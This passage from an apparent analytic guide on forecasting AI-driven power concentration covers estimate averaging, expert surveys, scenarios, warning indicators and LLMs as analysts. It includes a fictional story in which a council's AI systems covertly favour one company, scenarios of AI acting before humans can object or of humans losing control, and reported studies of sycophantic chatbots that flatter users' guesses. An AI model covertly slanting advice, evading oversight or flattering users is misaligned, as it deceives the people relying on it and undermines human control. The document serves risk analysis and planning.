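The smallest adjustment subtracts the same number of points from every estimate, stopping at zero. It cuts the estimate for extreme concentration by almost two-thirds and lowers the one for loss of human control to zero, though this person never said that outcome was impossible. Dividing every estimate by the same number is better here because it keeps the ratios between them.

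Estimates for different time spans should also be consistent with each other. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, give the example of a 1% chance of nuclear war each year. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Some people add up the yearly risks and get 100%, while others average them and get 1%.

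The two readers can also examine their own estimates by using the same formula to convert them into yearly chances. If the yearly chance of extreme concentration were constant, and the concentration lasted once it arrived, the doubter's 7% by the end of 2045 would mean about 0.4% a year, and the worried reader's 50% about 3.6%. Neither reader has to believe the risk is constant, but a doubter who thinks 0.4% is far too high for next year should be able to say when the risk rises.

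### What averaging adds

Averaging several people's estimates usually reduces error because some people guess too high and others too low. Mandel and colleagues tested this on the fifty analysts by comparing their answers with the calculated probabilities for the four tribes.

| Set of answers | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Individual analysts, as given | 23 |
| Individual analysts, coherentised | 15 |
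| All fifty analysts, coherentised and then averaged | 9 |

Coherentising the estimates cut the error by 35%, and averaging them brought the total reduction to 61%. Using the matrix did not improve accuracy. Coherentising helped the analysts who had used the matrix about twice as much as the others, because their totals were further from 100%. Afterwards, the two groups were about equally accurate.

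Most of the benefit of averaging came from very small groups. Adding a second person made a smaller error significantly more likely, as did adding a third, but no single addition after that made a significant difference. Mandel and colleagues also tried giving more weight to analysts whose original estimates were more coherent, but this worked slightly worse than a plain average.

However, averaging random numbers reduced the error by an amount similar to the 61%, because the average of many random answers is close to 25% for every tribe. An analyst who wrote 25% four times would have been off by 13.5 points, which is better than the typical analyst managed even after coherentising. So about two-thirds of the improvement from 23 points to 9 could be achieved without knowing anything about the prisoner.

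The rest does seem to reflect knowledge. The average of all fifty was more accurate than an estimate of 25% for every tribe. Larger groups also kept getting better at ranking the tribes correctly, while averages of more random numbers did not. For an assessment of AI and power, three to five people are enough to remove many careless errors. More people may still improve the ranking, especially if they know different things.

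Averaging may also work better without the matrix. Karvetski and Mandel report that in another 2020 experiment, people's averaged judgments were more accurate before they used ACH than after, and that the gap grew as more people were included. This may be because ACH pushed everyone's errors in the same direction, so they no longer cancelled out.

Some evidence also comes from real intelligence work. Mandel and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Stastny and Lehner of a classified prediction market where American analysts could see the group's combined forecast. The market's forecasts were substantially more accurate than conventionally produced forecasts on the same questions. Participants were volunteers who learned how their forecasts turned out, so combining their estimates probably explains only part of the difference.

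### Overcorrection and inconsistency

Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Restructuring structured analytic techniques in intelligence*, criticise the techniques for overlooking that biases have opposites. Training warns analysts about overconfidence but seldom about underconfidence, so it can make analysts who are already too cautious even less confident. Similarly, an analyst who worries about confirmation bias may discount good evidence because it supports their view.

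The concern that structured techniques make analysts too cautious is reasonable, because intelligence forecasts tend to be underconfident, meaning that events analysts call 70% likely happen more than 70% of the time. Mandel and Barnes found this in 2014 and corrected much of it by moving the forecasts further from 50%. But that doesn't show that the techniques caused the caution. Analysts may also hedge because a confident mistake would damage their careers.

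The other omission is random inconsistency, often called noise. Two analysts may judge the same evidence differently, as may one analyst on different days, even when no one leans towards a particular conclusion. Techniques with many loosely defined steps can make this worse.

In an example adapted from Mandel and colleagues, three analysts using the matrix agree that five items are mildly inconsistent with hypothesis A and that three items are more strongly inconsistent with hypothesis B. They differ only in how strong an inconsistency must be to earn a −2 instead of a −1. All three give A five marks of −1, for a total of −5. The first analyst gives B three marks of −2, for a total of −6, so A ranks first. The second gives B two marks of −2 and one of −1, for a total of −5, so the hypotheses tie. The third gives B three marks of −1, for a total of −3, so B ranks first.

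A team can easily measure the noise in its estimates by asking everyone to fill in the most important column, which for AI and power is the one on AI research, again after two weeks without looking at their earlier answers. If the same person's figure for seizure moves from 45% to 30% with no new evidence, differences of that size between two people may not mean much. Averaging the estimates reduces this kind of error in a way that another warning about bias can't.

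Training can make people's judgments more consistent. Karvetski and Mandel describe a 2015 study in which Mandel gave intelligence analysts eight problems, each with two hypotheses. Only 53% of the analysts always chose the hypothesis they had just rated more probable. After brief training in Bayes' rule using tree diagrams, 83% did. These figures measure whether each analyst's answers were consistent with each other, not whether their forecasts come true.

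The Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a forecasting tournament on world events, reported that the best forecasters benefited from probability training and from working in teams, according to a summary quoted in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Those forecasters also scored higher on intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness, and spent longer on their forecasts, so training explains only part of their success. They also learned fairly soon whether they had been right, which people making forecasts about 2045 will not.

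### Forecasting nineteen years ahead

Long-range forecasts are usually worse than short-range ones, but how much worse depends on the subject. Tetlock and colleagues were able to check forecasts after 25 years, which is rare. In 1988 and 1997, small groups of forecasters estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they did the same for changes to national borders.

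The researchers scored each forecast by squaring the gap between the probability and what happened, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and the other forecasters 0.057. Over 10 and 25 years, the specialists also clearly beat a forecast of no change and one based on how often such changes occurred. On borders, the specialists did no better than the others, averaging 0.097 against 0.092, and the error grew 2.5 times faster as the horizon lengthened.

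Forecasting 25 years ahead is therefore sometimes possible. But only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly and have known causes. Specialists could also start from a list of countries with past or present weapons programmes, whereas nobody has a comparable list of past attempts to control the world with AI.

Forecasts of new technology have a poorer record. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites a review by Fye and coworkers, which found that 38–39% of technology forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer-range ones did. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year, so a prediction made in 2026 about 2045 would count as right if it came true between about 2039 and 2051.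 These figures are success rates for dated predictions, so they don't mean that any particular scenario has a 14% chance.

*On the Limits of Prediction* (2026) argues mathematically that when today's information is of little use for predicting a distant outcome, even the best possible forecast is barely better than the base rate, however much work goes into it. Forecasters have no agreed base rate to fall back on for extreme power concentration, as the doubter's 5% and the worried reader's 40% show.

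Even an excellent forecast may be impossible to check. Open Philanthropy notes that many old long-range forecasts were too imprecise to score, and that a government may stop reliably measuring what a forecast was about. A team should therefore prefer measures that several organisations already publish, and name a substitute for each.

### Errors that everybody shares

Averaging removes only the errors that differ between people. Suppose each person's estimate is typically off by 15 points in a random direction. In the right-hand column below, every estimate is also 20 points too high, perhaps because everyone relies on the same few articles.

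| People in the average | Typical error without a shared bias | Typical error with a shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 points | 25 points |
| 3 | 8.7 points | 21.8 points |
| 10 | 4.7 points | 20.6 points |
| 50 | 2.1 points | 20.1 points |

The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, while the shared error stays at 20 points. Fifty people who make the same mistake will agree closely, and the team may take their agreement for accuracy.

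Shared errors are a serious danger in a field this small, where most people have probably read the same work. Doubters may share the opposite error if they all assume that the next twenty years will resemble the last twenty. Adding a historian of coups, an official who buys military software or a trade union organiser would probably help more than adding ten AI researchers.

### What 272 experts expected by 2030

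The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues is the closest thing to a large expert forecast on the subject. Its panel of 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI, including power centralisation, in three rounds between September and November 2025. Eighty of them said they had expertise in power centralisation.

For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show what they expected over the next five years. The points must total 100, so the researchers don't need to coherentise them. For power centralisation, the experts gave catastrophic harm an average of 18.0% if governments and organisations take no further measures against AI risks, and 11% if they take pragmatic and cost-effective ones. When all the experts could name three top concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at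 26.8%.

The panel's average of 18% has a 95% confidence interval of 12.1% to 24.8%. This interval describes the uncertainty in the average and is a poor guide to how far apart the experts were. Saeri and colleagues report that experts diverged sharply on the probability of catastrophic outcomes because there is no historical base rate, and they list power centralisation among the risks with more disagreement.

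The panel was answering a different question, so its 18% by 2030 does not show that the worried reader is right, even though it is well above the doubter's 7% by 2045. Saeri and colleagues use the phrase "extreme power centralization" in their summary, but the definition they gave the experts covers any AI-driven concentration of power and resources in "certain entities or groups" that leads to unfair benefits and more inequality. A few technology companies growing much richer would qualify.

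The definition of "catastrophic" was also broad, covering more than a million deaths, a financial loss of over $100 billion, or "authoritarian lock-in". In their comments, one expert pointed to the ten largest companies' growing share of the American stock market, and another to the money investors would lose if dominant AI companies squeezed out start-ups. Neither is close to a hundred people making every important decision. A narrower definition would lower the estimate and a later date would raise it, but the combined effect cannot be worked out from the study.

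The panel may also lean towards concern. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 20% completed the survey, and people worried about AI are probably more likely to take part. The experts rated only risks in their own areas, and 79% came from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Even so, the result shows that serious concern about AI and power extends well beyond the few dozen people who work on the problem.

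Other recent forecasts cover only parts of the argument, mainly when AI will gain certain capabilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report largely drafted by language models and checked by researchers, reviews many of them. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Rewording the same question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years, which is more than half the time left until 2045.

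Agreeing on clearer definitions would remove only some of the disagreement between team members' estimates. Sarma et al. find that even colleagues with similar training who study the same data often come to very different views about when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.

### Ranges, and when to leave out the number

A single figure for extreme concentration would hide most of what the team has learned. Averaging the doubter's 7% and the worried reader's 50% gives about 29%, which neither of them believes. Multiplying their odds and taking the square root, which is another way to average them, gives about 22%. Tetlock and colleagues explain that a simple average is enough when people have much the same information and differ only by random error. These two readers have the same information but different starting points, so the team should report both estimates and explain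 the gap.

Each estimate should come with a range and an explanation of what the range measures. The changes to the matrix produced estimates from 2% to 10% for the doubter and from 24% to 57% for the worried reader. Those ranges cover mistakes about the evidence but not about the starting estimates, so they understate each reader's total uncertainty. A figure such as 18.75% is useful for checking the arithmetic, but a report based on guesses should round it to "about 20%".

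Sometimes the team should leave a number out. If its members would still classify the same hypothetical future as different outcomes, they are estimating different things, and an average of their answers is meaningless. If they can't tell seizure from dependence, they should give only a combined probability for the two. If all the estimators came from one camp, the team can describe that camp's view but shouldn't present the average as a general forecast.

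Replacing the number with "a real possibility" doesn't solve these problems, because one reader will take the phrase to mean 5% and another 50%. The team can instead publish the likelihood ratio and the assumptions behind it, and let readers apply the ratio to their own starting estimates. If the team can't defend a ratio either, it should say which disagreement prevents it from doing so.

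## Scenarios, warning signs and plans when the odds stay unknown

Officials may have to decide whether to prepare for extreme power concentration while one reader still puts the odds at 7% and the other at 50%. Scenarios can help them decide. A scenario is a story about how one possible future could come about. Its writer has to work out who does what, in which order, and why nobody stops them, which often reveals steps the writer had never thought about. A scenario doesn't show how likely its story is, though readers may feel that it does.

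### The Apex story in five steps

The fictional 80,000 Hours story suggested for the premortem is about a company called Apex AI. It has five main steps:

1. In 2029, Apex's AI becomes as good at AI research as human scientists, and its abilities then grow very fast. Rivals, including Chinese ones, are months behind.
2. Afraid of China, the US government puts all American AI development under a secret council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.
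3. By 2032, most federal tax revenue comes from AI companies, and the council makes the most important decisions about military AI, infrastructure and the redistribution of income.
4. The council's AI systems subtly favour Apex, and nobody detects it. The president proposes blocking a merger that would give Apex control of 60% of the computing power for American AI, but drops the idea when the council's economic models predict collapse.
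5. By 2035, the American economy has tripled while other countries have stagnated, and a few executives get their way on every major decision.

Each of the five steps sounds plausible once the one before it has happened. If a reader gives each step a 70% chance on that condition, the probability of the whole story is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. For the story to have even odds, each step would need a probability of about 87%.

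Evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the whole chain, a point that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes about AI catastrophes in general. The TasteVal result, for example, bears mainly on the first step. A reader who became certain of that step would raise their estimate for the whole chain only from 17% to 24%.

Doubters can misuse this arithmetic to make any story look very unlikely, by cutting it into ten steps and giving each 70%, which leaves under 3%. But if the ten steps are just the original five cut in half, each half should get about 84%, and the total stays at 17%. The 17% also covers only one route. Power could become just as concentrated without a council, a merger or a rivalry with China, so extreme concentration has to be more probable than Apex.

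The story could also end in either "seizure" or "dependence", depending on whether the executives slanted the council's systems on purpose.

### What scenarios do to forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected political experts' forecasts for almost twenty years, tested what happens when experts explore scenarios in detail. Collins describes the exercise in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*. When the experts were asked simply whether Canada would break up, their probabilities added up to 100%. They then gave probabilities for many specific combinations of election results, referendum results, economic downturns and ill feeling, and these added up to 158% on average, another example of the unpacking effect.

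The experts whom Tetlock called foxes did worst in this exercise. Foxes draw on many ideas and usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, but here the foxes' probabilities added up to 209%. Scaling the answers back to 100% still left the foxes only as accurate as the hedgehogs. Econlib (2006) adds that the experts had raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen, and that foxes who specialised in the topic were the most prone to this. This is worrying because most teams would want to recruit open-minded specialists.

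The usual defence of scenarios is that people are too sure of a single forecast and need to consider a wider range. Schoemaker suggests that scenarios counteract this overconfidence with another bias, people's tendency to find a detailed story more probable than it is.

The evidence that scenarios widen people's forecast ranges is mixed. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) report that business students in Schoemaker's 1993 study gave wider ranges after using scenarios, but that psychology students in a 1996 study became more confident in their forecasts. Only the 1996 study had a control group.

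Phadnis and colleagues ran workshops in which experts on American freight transport judged investments over the next 30 years. The experts' overall confidence didn't change, but those who had studied a single scenario often changed their minds to suit it. When they changed their judgment of an investment that was useful in the scenario, the new judgment was more favourable 63% of the time, compared with 47% for changed judgments in general. A team that circulates only the Apex story can expect a similar shift.

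Seeing several scenarios had a more useful effect. The share of recommendations for the least flexible way of investing fell from 65% to 50%. These workshops had no control group either, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect.

The best test of whether scenarios spoil forecasts is a randomised one, reported in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014). Some forecasters received about 45 minutes of scenario training, which taught them to imagine more futures but also warned them against probabilities that add up to more than 100%. They forecast better than people with no training and worse than people trained in probability. Among forecasters working alone, the average error in a question's first week was 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training,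 on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). So scenarios needn't spoil forecasts if people know to check that their probabilities don't exceed 100% in total. But the questions stayed open for about three months on average, and nobody has run such a test over nineteen years.

This suggests using scenarios to find options and warning signs, without letting them influence the probability estimates. The team should record its estimates before anyone writes a scenario, and then write at least one for each of the five outcomes, including the dull ones. *Dark Speculation* (2025) also suggests having one group write the catastrophe scenarios and another estimate how likely they are. It supports this with a model in which the estimators' errors shrink as the catastrophe gets bigger. That is hard to believe for an outcome with no precedent, but separating the two jobs takes little effort.

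Vivid stories need particular care when the readers are officials. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports on AI-assisted stories that make a distant policy risk feel closer by showing people what it would mean for their own lives. Both futures it tested were bad. An official who reads such a story about Apex may well feel more alarmed without learning anything new about whether it will happen.

### Sampling scenarios instead of picking them

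People who choose scenarios freely tend to choose what already frightens them. Of the 15 National Planning Scenarios that the US government used to prepare for disasters, 12 concerned terrorism. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) warns that this skewed the resulting list of what the government should be able to do. Britain made a different mistake. Pandemic influenza topped its risk register from 2008 to 2020, but its plans didn't anticipate a virus that people could spread without symptoms.

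Mengesha and colleagues propose committing to a few dimensions in advance and writing a scenario for every combination. For power concentration, they ask whether anybody intends the outcome, whether the actor has the authority to use AI for this purpose, and whether the AI systems take the decisive action themselves or a person approves it. Each question has two possible answers, which gives eight scenarios.

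Two opposite corners show how different these can be:

- *Intended, illegitimate, automated.* A small group inside an institution turns AI systems to a purpose that nobody authorised. The systems act before anyone outside the group can object.
- *Unintended, legitimate, human-approved.* Ministries in many countries lawfully buy advice from the same supplier. Officials approve every recommendation, usually because it is better than their own idea. Fifteen years later, no ministry has anyone left who could do the work without the supplier, and its owners discover that governments do whatever they prefer.

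A planner who had read only the Apex story might not prepare for either case. In the first, a government needs to detect the plot and cut off the systems within hours. In the second, there is no plot to detect and no obvious day to declare an emergency, so keeping rival suppliers in business and retaining staff who can still do the work would help more.

The method makes the researchers' choices visible, but it doesn't remove bias, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. Another team might ask different questions, such as whether the actor is a company or a government, or whether events take weeks or decades, and would get eight different cases. Where several scenarios fitted one combination, the researchers kept the more severe. Most of their scenarios also fit rapid AI progress better than slow progress. A skeptic could fairly say that the scenarios reflect the fears of people who were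 already worried. That is acceptable in a tool for planning responses, but it means that nobody should treat the number of scenarios as evidence.

### From scenarios to plans

The next step is to identify what a government would need to be able to do in each scenario. Mengesha and colleagues list 65 capabilities, each combining an action with a target, such as containing AI systems that are already in use. For each scenario, raters write down their reasons and then answer three yes-or-no questions: does the scenario call for this capability, could a competent government improvise it in time, and would the response fail without it? They also rate, on three-point scales, how much the capability would help and how much it would harm others.

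A government can then apply different rules to the same ratings:

| Rule | A capability counts in a scenario if... |
|---|---|
| Useful in most futures | it helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | it changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | it helps, and costs only money and effort |
| No substitute | it helps, and the response fails without it |
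| Insurance against the worst | it helps, has no substitute, and the scenario threatens humanity's existence |

In the pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under almost every rule. The exception was the "decisive only" rule, under which containing AI systems already in use led with 32% of scenarios and mobilising institutions counted in just 4%. The most broadly useful preparations therefore differed from those that could stop a crisis. The very worst scenarios added only a few preparations, all for containing AI models, the computers they run on, the services that use them and the surrounding infrastructure.

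The pilot also suggests that governments need to prepare much of this before a crisis. Mengesha and colleagues put the gap between what the scenarios called for and what a government could improvise at 57% for power concentration, compared with 36% for cyberattacks. In one power-concentration scenario, "Winning the AGI Race", they rated none of the capabilities as indispensable. They think either the list is missing something or the problem isn't suited to crisis response. The second explanation seems likely for any company or country that gets far ahead lawfully.

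These results are only a demonstration. The researchers rated 13 of the 65 capabilities themselves, each at most twice, and they say they consider the rankings tentative. A full set of ratings would take thousands of expert judgments.

A deeper problem, particularly for power concentration, is that the raters assume a government acting in good faith. In several of the eight cases, the government or somebody in it may be the culprit, so each capability should get two sets of ratings, one assuming an honest government and one assuming that the person in charge of the capability is the danger.

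A government also can't work out from the ratings how much to spend. Sarma and colleagues note that defence planners prepare for serious contingencies without first agreeing how probable they are. This works for measures that are cheap relative to the harm. If a measure would remove a tenth of the risk, and the harm would be 1,000 times what the measure costs, it is worth buying at any probability above 1%. The doubter, at 7%, and the worried reader, at 50%, should then both support it. If the harm would be only 50 times the cost, the probability has to be above 20%, and their disagreement about the probability matters again.

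### Choosing indicators

An indicator is an event named in advance that would change the estimate. It needs a threshold, a date and a source that will still exist on that date. Most importantly, the event must be more likely under some of the rival hypotheses than under others.

*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic, 2020) argued for combining scenarios with probability forecasts, and *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, 2026) does this step by step. Its method is to break each scenario into the forces behind it and the signals those forces would produce, turn the signals into questions with definite answers, and keep the questions whose answers would be most informative. In the Apex story, for example, the president fails to block a merger. The force behind this is that formal checks no longer work, and the question is whether courts and parliaments can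 still make a powerful AI developer give something up.

The table lists six indicators. Its percentages, like those in the matrix, are illustrative guesses, in this case of how likely each event is to happen by its date under each outcome. The last two columns give the likelihood ratio for extreme concentration against the other outcomes, using the shares within each side that both readers reached after the evidence of 2026.

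| Indicator and threshold | By the end of | Spread | Concentrated but checked | Seizure | Dependence | No human control | Ratio if it happens | Ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chooses and completes over half the research projects at a leading laboratory, according to outside evaluators | 2028 | 15% | 25% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 1.7 | 0.78 |
| One developer's best model, released or not, is a year ahead of every rival's at two yearly checks in a row | 2030 | 5% | 10% | 25% | 30% | 10% | 3.4 | 0.79 |
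| Courts or parliaments in the ten largest economies twice force a leading developer or a head of government to give up an AI system, contract or merger | 2030 | 60% | 70% | 40% | 35% | 40% | 0.61 | 1.6 |
| Auditors in three G7 countries find that pensions, tax collection or air defence couldn't change AI supplier within a year | 2031 | 15% | 35% | 45% | 65% | 60% | 1.8 | 0.66 |
| One of the ten largest economies uses armed AI systems against its own people, with no soldier in a position to refuse | 2032 | 5% | 15% | 35% | 15% | 20% | 2.2 | 0.84 |
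| In drills, staff at a quarter of the power grids, banks and ministries tested can't overrule their AI systems within a day | 2033 | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 50% | 1.3 | 0.96 |

The year-long lead is the most informative warning sign. If it happens, the doubter should go from 7% to about 21% and the worried reader from 50% to about 77%. If it hasn't happened by 2030, the doubter should drop to about 6% and the worried reader to about 44%. The doubter's estimate falls so little because most futures that end in extreme concentration wouldn't have produced such a lead by then.

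The drills hardly affect the estimate for extreme concentration, but they are the best way to tell whether people are losing control altogether. The third indicator is included because doubters should be able to name events that would support their view, and not rely only on the absence of warning signs. The six indicators also overlap. For example, automated research would make a long lead more likely, so analysts should not multiply all the ratios together.

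The threshold for the lead needs two safeguards. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that laggards eventually catch up on measures with a ceiling, such as the percentage of test questions answered correctly, but that leaders can stay ahead on measures without one. So the evaluators should use a measure with no ceiling, such as the length of the tasks a model can finish. Even where laggards eventually catch up, the gap usually grows first, which is why the indicator requires two checks in a row. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) similarly warns against mistaking a temporary surge of power for a lasting change.

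Two tempting indicators are not on the list. One is the ten largest companies' share of the American stock market, which an expert in the study by Saeri and colleagues called "fairly conclusive" evidence of centralisation. It is decent evidence about wealth today, but investors might bid up the same ten companies in any of the five futures, including one where AI spreads slowly and the largest companies sell most of it. Their share of the market could even fall on the way to extreme concentration, if the winner were a government project with no stock to sell.

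The other is a large new defence contract for an AI company. Armies will buy AI if it works at all, whether or not courts and voters can still control how armies use it, so the ratio is close to 1. Only the contract's terms can be informative, for instance if they make the army's systems obey one person.

Scheduling reviews by date alone isn't enough, because a lot could happen before the end of 2028. Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers for reassessment, including AI completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. They also think yearly reviews would be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s. It seems sensible to check the indicator for AI research automation every three months, the others once a year, and the scenarios themselves whenever an indicator crosses its threshold. Without such reviews, outdated scenarios can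 keep influencing plans. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the National Planning Scenarios from the mid-2000s were still shaping the list of capabilities long after the threats had changed.

### How indicators fail

Some people choose their indicators after the event. After a merger, for example, they may say that mergers were always the sign to watch. With enough candidates, at least one will nearly always appear, even if power stays spread out. If an analyst has 20 possible warning signs in mind, and each has an independent 10% chance of appearing in that case, the chance of seeing at least one is 88%. A dated list written in advance prevents this, provided the team reports every indicator on it, including those that did not appear.

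The people being watched may also change their behaviour. A developer who knows that the threshold is a one-year lead can delay its internal tests or show evaluators a weaker model. Tests also become less useful without any cheating. Sarma and colleagues report that leading AI benchmarks often become too easy within two years of release, and that test questions leak into training data. The team should keep some tests private, measure the same thing in more than one way, and never rely on the company or ministry concerned as the only source of a figure.

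The most common failure may simply be that nobody has the job of looking into the problem. Mengesha and colleagues couldn't find any British government body responsible for working out what the state as a whole must be able to do in an AI crisis. They recommend assigning a lead institution for each type of crisis beforehand, which costs little.

Every indicator needs a named person to check it, a deputy, and a written statement of what happens if it crosses the threshold. For power concentration, that person shouldn't answer to anyone whose actions the indicator tracks, and a second group in another country should do the same check. Both checks also need a rule for missing data. If a laboratory withdraws the evaluators' access in 2029, the entry for that year should be "not checked", and the team should compare how likely the withdrawal would be under each of the five outcomes.

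## Using AI models as analysts and critics

Few teams have time to write hypotheses, fill in a matrix, draft scenarios and check indicators every year, so many assessors give part of the work to a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In *LLM SATs FTW*, Roberts (2025) argued that models could make it practical for security analysts to use the techniques they ought to use but often can't. A model can fill thirty matrix cells in a minute, but the quality of its work depends on the task.

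### Listing the hypotheses

In an early trial described in *What ChatGPT Can and Can't Do for Intelligence*, Coulthart, Keller and Young (2023) gave GPT-4 Heuer's eight steps and asked whether Russia would use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. The model offered three hypotheses: Russia would use nuclear weapons, fight only a conventional war, or use the weapons only as a bargaining tool. Coulthart and colleagues compared the result to an entry-level analyst's first draft. It had the typical beginner's fault of overlapping hypotheses. A country can threaten a nuclear strike while fighting a conventional war, so the last two could both be true.

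Models have improved a lot since then. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, July 2026) tested 15 of them on 988 cases from six fields. The researchers took research papers, financial analyses, accident investigations and reports on computer failures, removed the conclusions and kept the facts. Each model had to propose hypotheses worth investigating and support them, once by answering directly and once with a library of 12 structured techniques to choose from, including the competing-hypotheses matrix.

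Another AI model then compared the answers in pairs and picked the better one, based on criteria such as how well the facts supported the hypotheses and how many different directions they covered. It judged each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and its choices determined each model's rating, as game results do in chess. Human experts judged 1,500 of the comparisons and ranked the models in almost the same order.

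On average, the techniques made no difference. Nine models did better with them and six did worse, from a gain of 88 points for Kimi K2.5 to a loss of 58 for Claude Opus 4.6. (Without the techniques, the best and worst models were more than 300 points apart.) But the average hides a split between two kinds of case:

| Fields | Hypotheses per answer | Models that improved with the techniques | Average change |
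|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, computer failures, accidents | Several | 11 of 15 | +25 points |
| Biomedicine, machine learning, social science | One | 3 of 15 | −25 points |

The first row is more relevant here because an assessment of AI and power needs several rival hypotheses, and the results in that row are mildly encouraging. However, some models listed many explanations while working and then left most of them out of the final answer, so an assessor should ask for the working list too.

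The models chose which techniques to use, so the benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of the matrix. It also measured how good the hypotheses looked, not whether they were true. When the models answered directly, hypotheses taken from the experts' own documents ranked fourth, behind those of three models. The best models may be better than experts at this task, or the judge may favor the way models write.

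A list of candidate answers from an AI model can look good and still omit the right one. Pareschi (2026), in *Analytic Abduction*, points out that the candidates a model generates limit what any later analysis can contain. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, warns that these tools may push analysts towards the most common interpretations. This matters here because a few articles supply most of the published scenarios of AI-driven power concentration.

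### Filling in the cells

There is less evidence on whether models fill in a matrix well. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model extracts claims and evidence from documents and marks which items support or undermine rival claims. People can override the marks, and they must accept the model's proposed changes to the argument before these take effect. This division of labour is sensible, but the system was tried with only four professionals, so the trial can't show whether it leads to better judgments.

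Researchers have measured confirmation bias in models more thoroughly, usually with a game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. A player sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and must find the rule behind them by proposing other triples. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" tends to try 8, 10, 12. If the real rule is "any increasing numbers", triples like this will always fit it and never expose the mistake.

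*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) tested 12 models on a word-based version of the task of guessing a rule from examples. The examples might all be vertebrates, for instance, when the rule is "animals". Success rates ranged from 12% to 75%, and models that tested examples outside their own hypothesis did better. Examples that fit the hypothesis made up 27% of the tests run by GPT-5.2-Chat, the best model, compared with 66% to 82% for models that don't reason before answering.

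Instructions borrowed from research on people can help models. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) tested two. The first told models to try an example opposite in some respect to the last one, and the second told them to work out two complementary rules at once. Among models that reason before answering, the average success rate rose from 42% to 56%. Among models that don't, the first instruction raised it from 19% to 25% and the second lowered it to 13%.

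Newer models have surpassed most of the models in both studies, so the exact rates are out of date. The game also measures one-sided searching, whereas filling in a matrix mostly involves weighing evidence. Still, telling a model to look for evidence against its first answer takes almost no effort.

### Agreement with the user

Models also tend to agree with whoever is asking. Batista and Griffiths (2026) note in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that a user who asks whether films are getting longer is likely to be told yes, as is a user who asks whether they are getting shorter. If a model would agree either way, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives an analyst no reason to revise an estimate.

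Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play Wason's game with a chatbot supplying the examples. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Of the people who saw random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule. Of those who used GPT-5.1 with no special instructions on which examples to choose, only 5.9% did, and they became more confident. Batista and Griffiths explain that if a chatbot picks examples to fit a person's guess, even a perfectly rational person who takes them for a fair sample will become more confident without getting closer to the truth.

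A larger experiment, reported in Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), is more reassuring. It asked 1,500 people to make decisions drawn from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or which way to forecast the stock market. The AI gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they used the AI than if they decided without AI. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted the reverse.

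They attribute this to the useful information still in the advice and to users allowing for the flattery. A version with instructions to be even more agreeable brought people together less. Whether the AI has something new to offer may therefore explain the difference between the two experiments. The doubter and the worried reader already have the same evidence and disagree mainly about their starting estimates, so a chatbot would probably do less to bring them together.

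### Arguing the other side

An AI critic can improve a group's decision when the members have the facts they need between them. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member held some facts that the others lacked. Without AI, 32.6% of the groups agreed on the right candidate, compared with 56.5% of those with an AI facilitator, which didn't know the answer.

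The facilitator summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members and played devil's advocate when the group seemed to agree too early. The experiment can't separate the effects of these three roles. Córdova and colleagues also leave open whether such help works on questions with no correct answer to find, such as today's questions about 2045.

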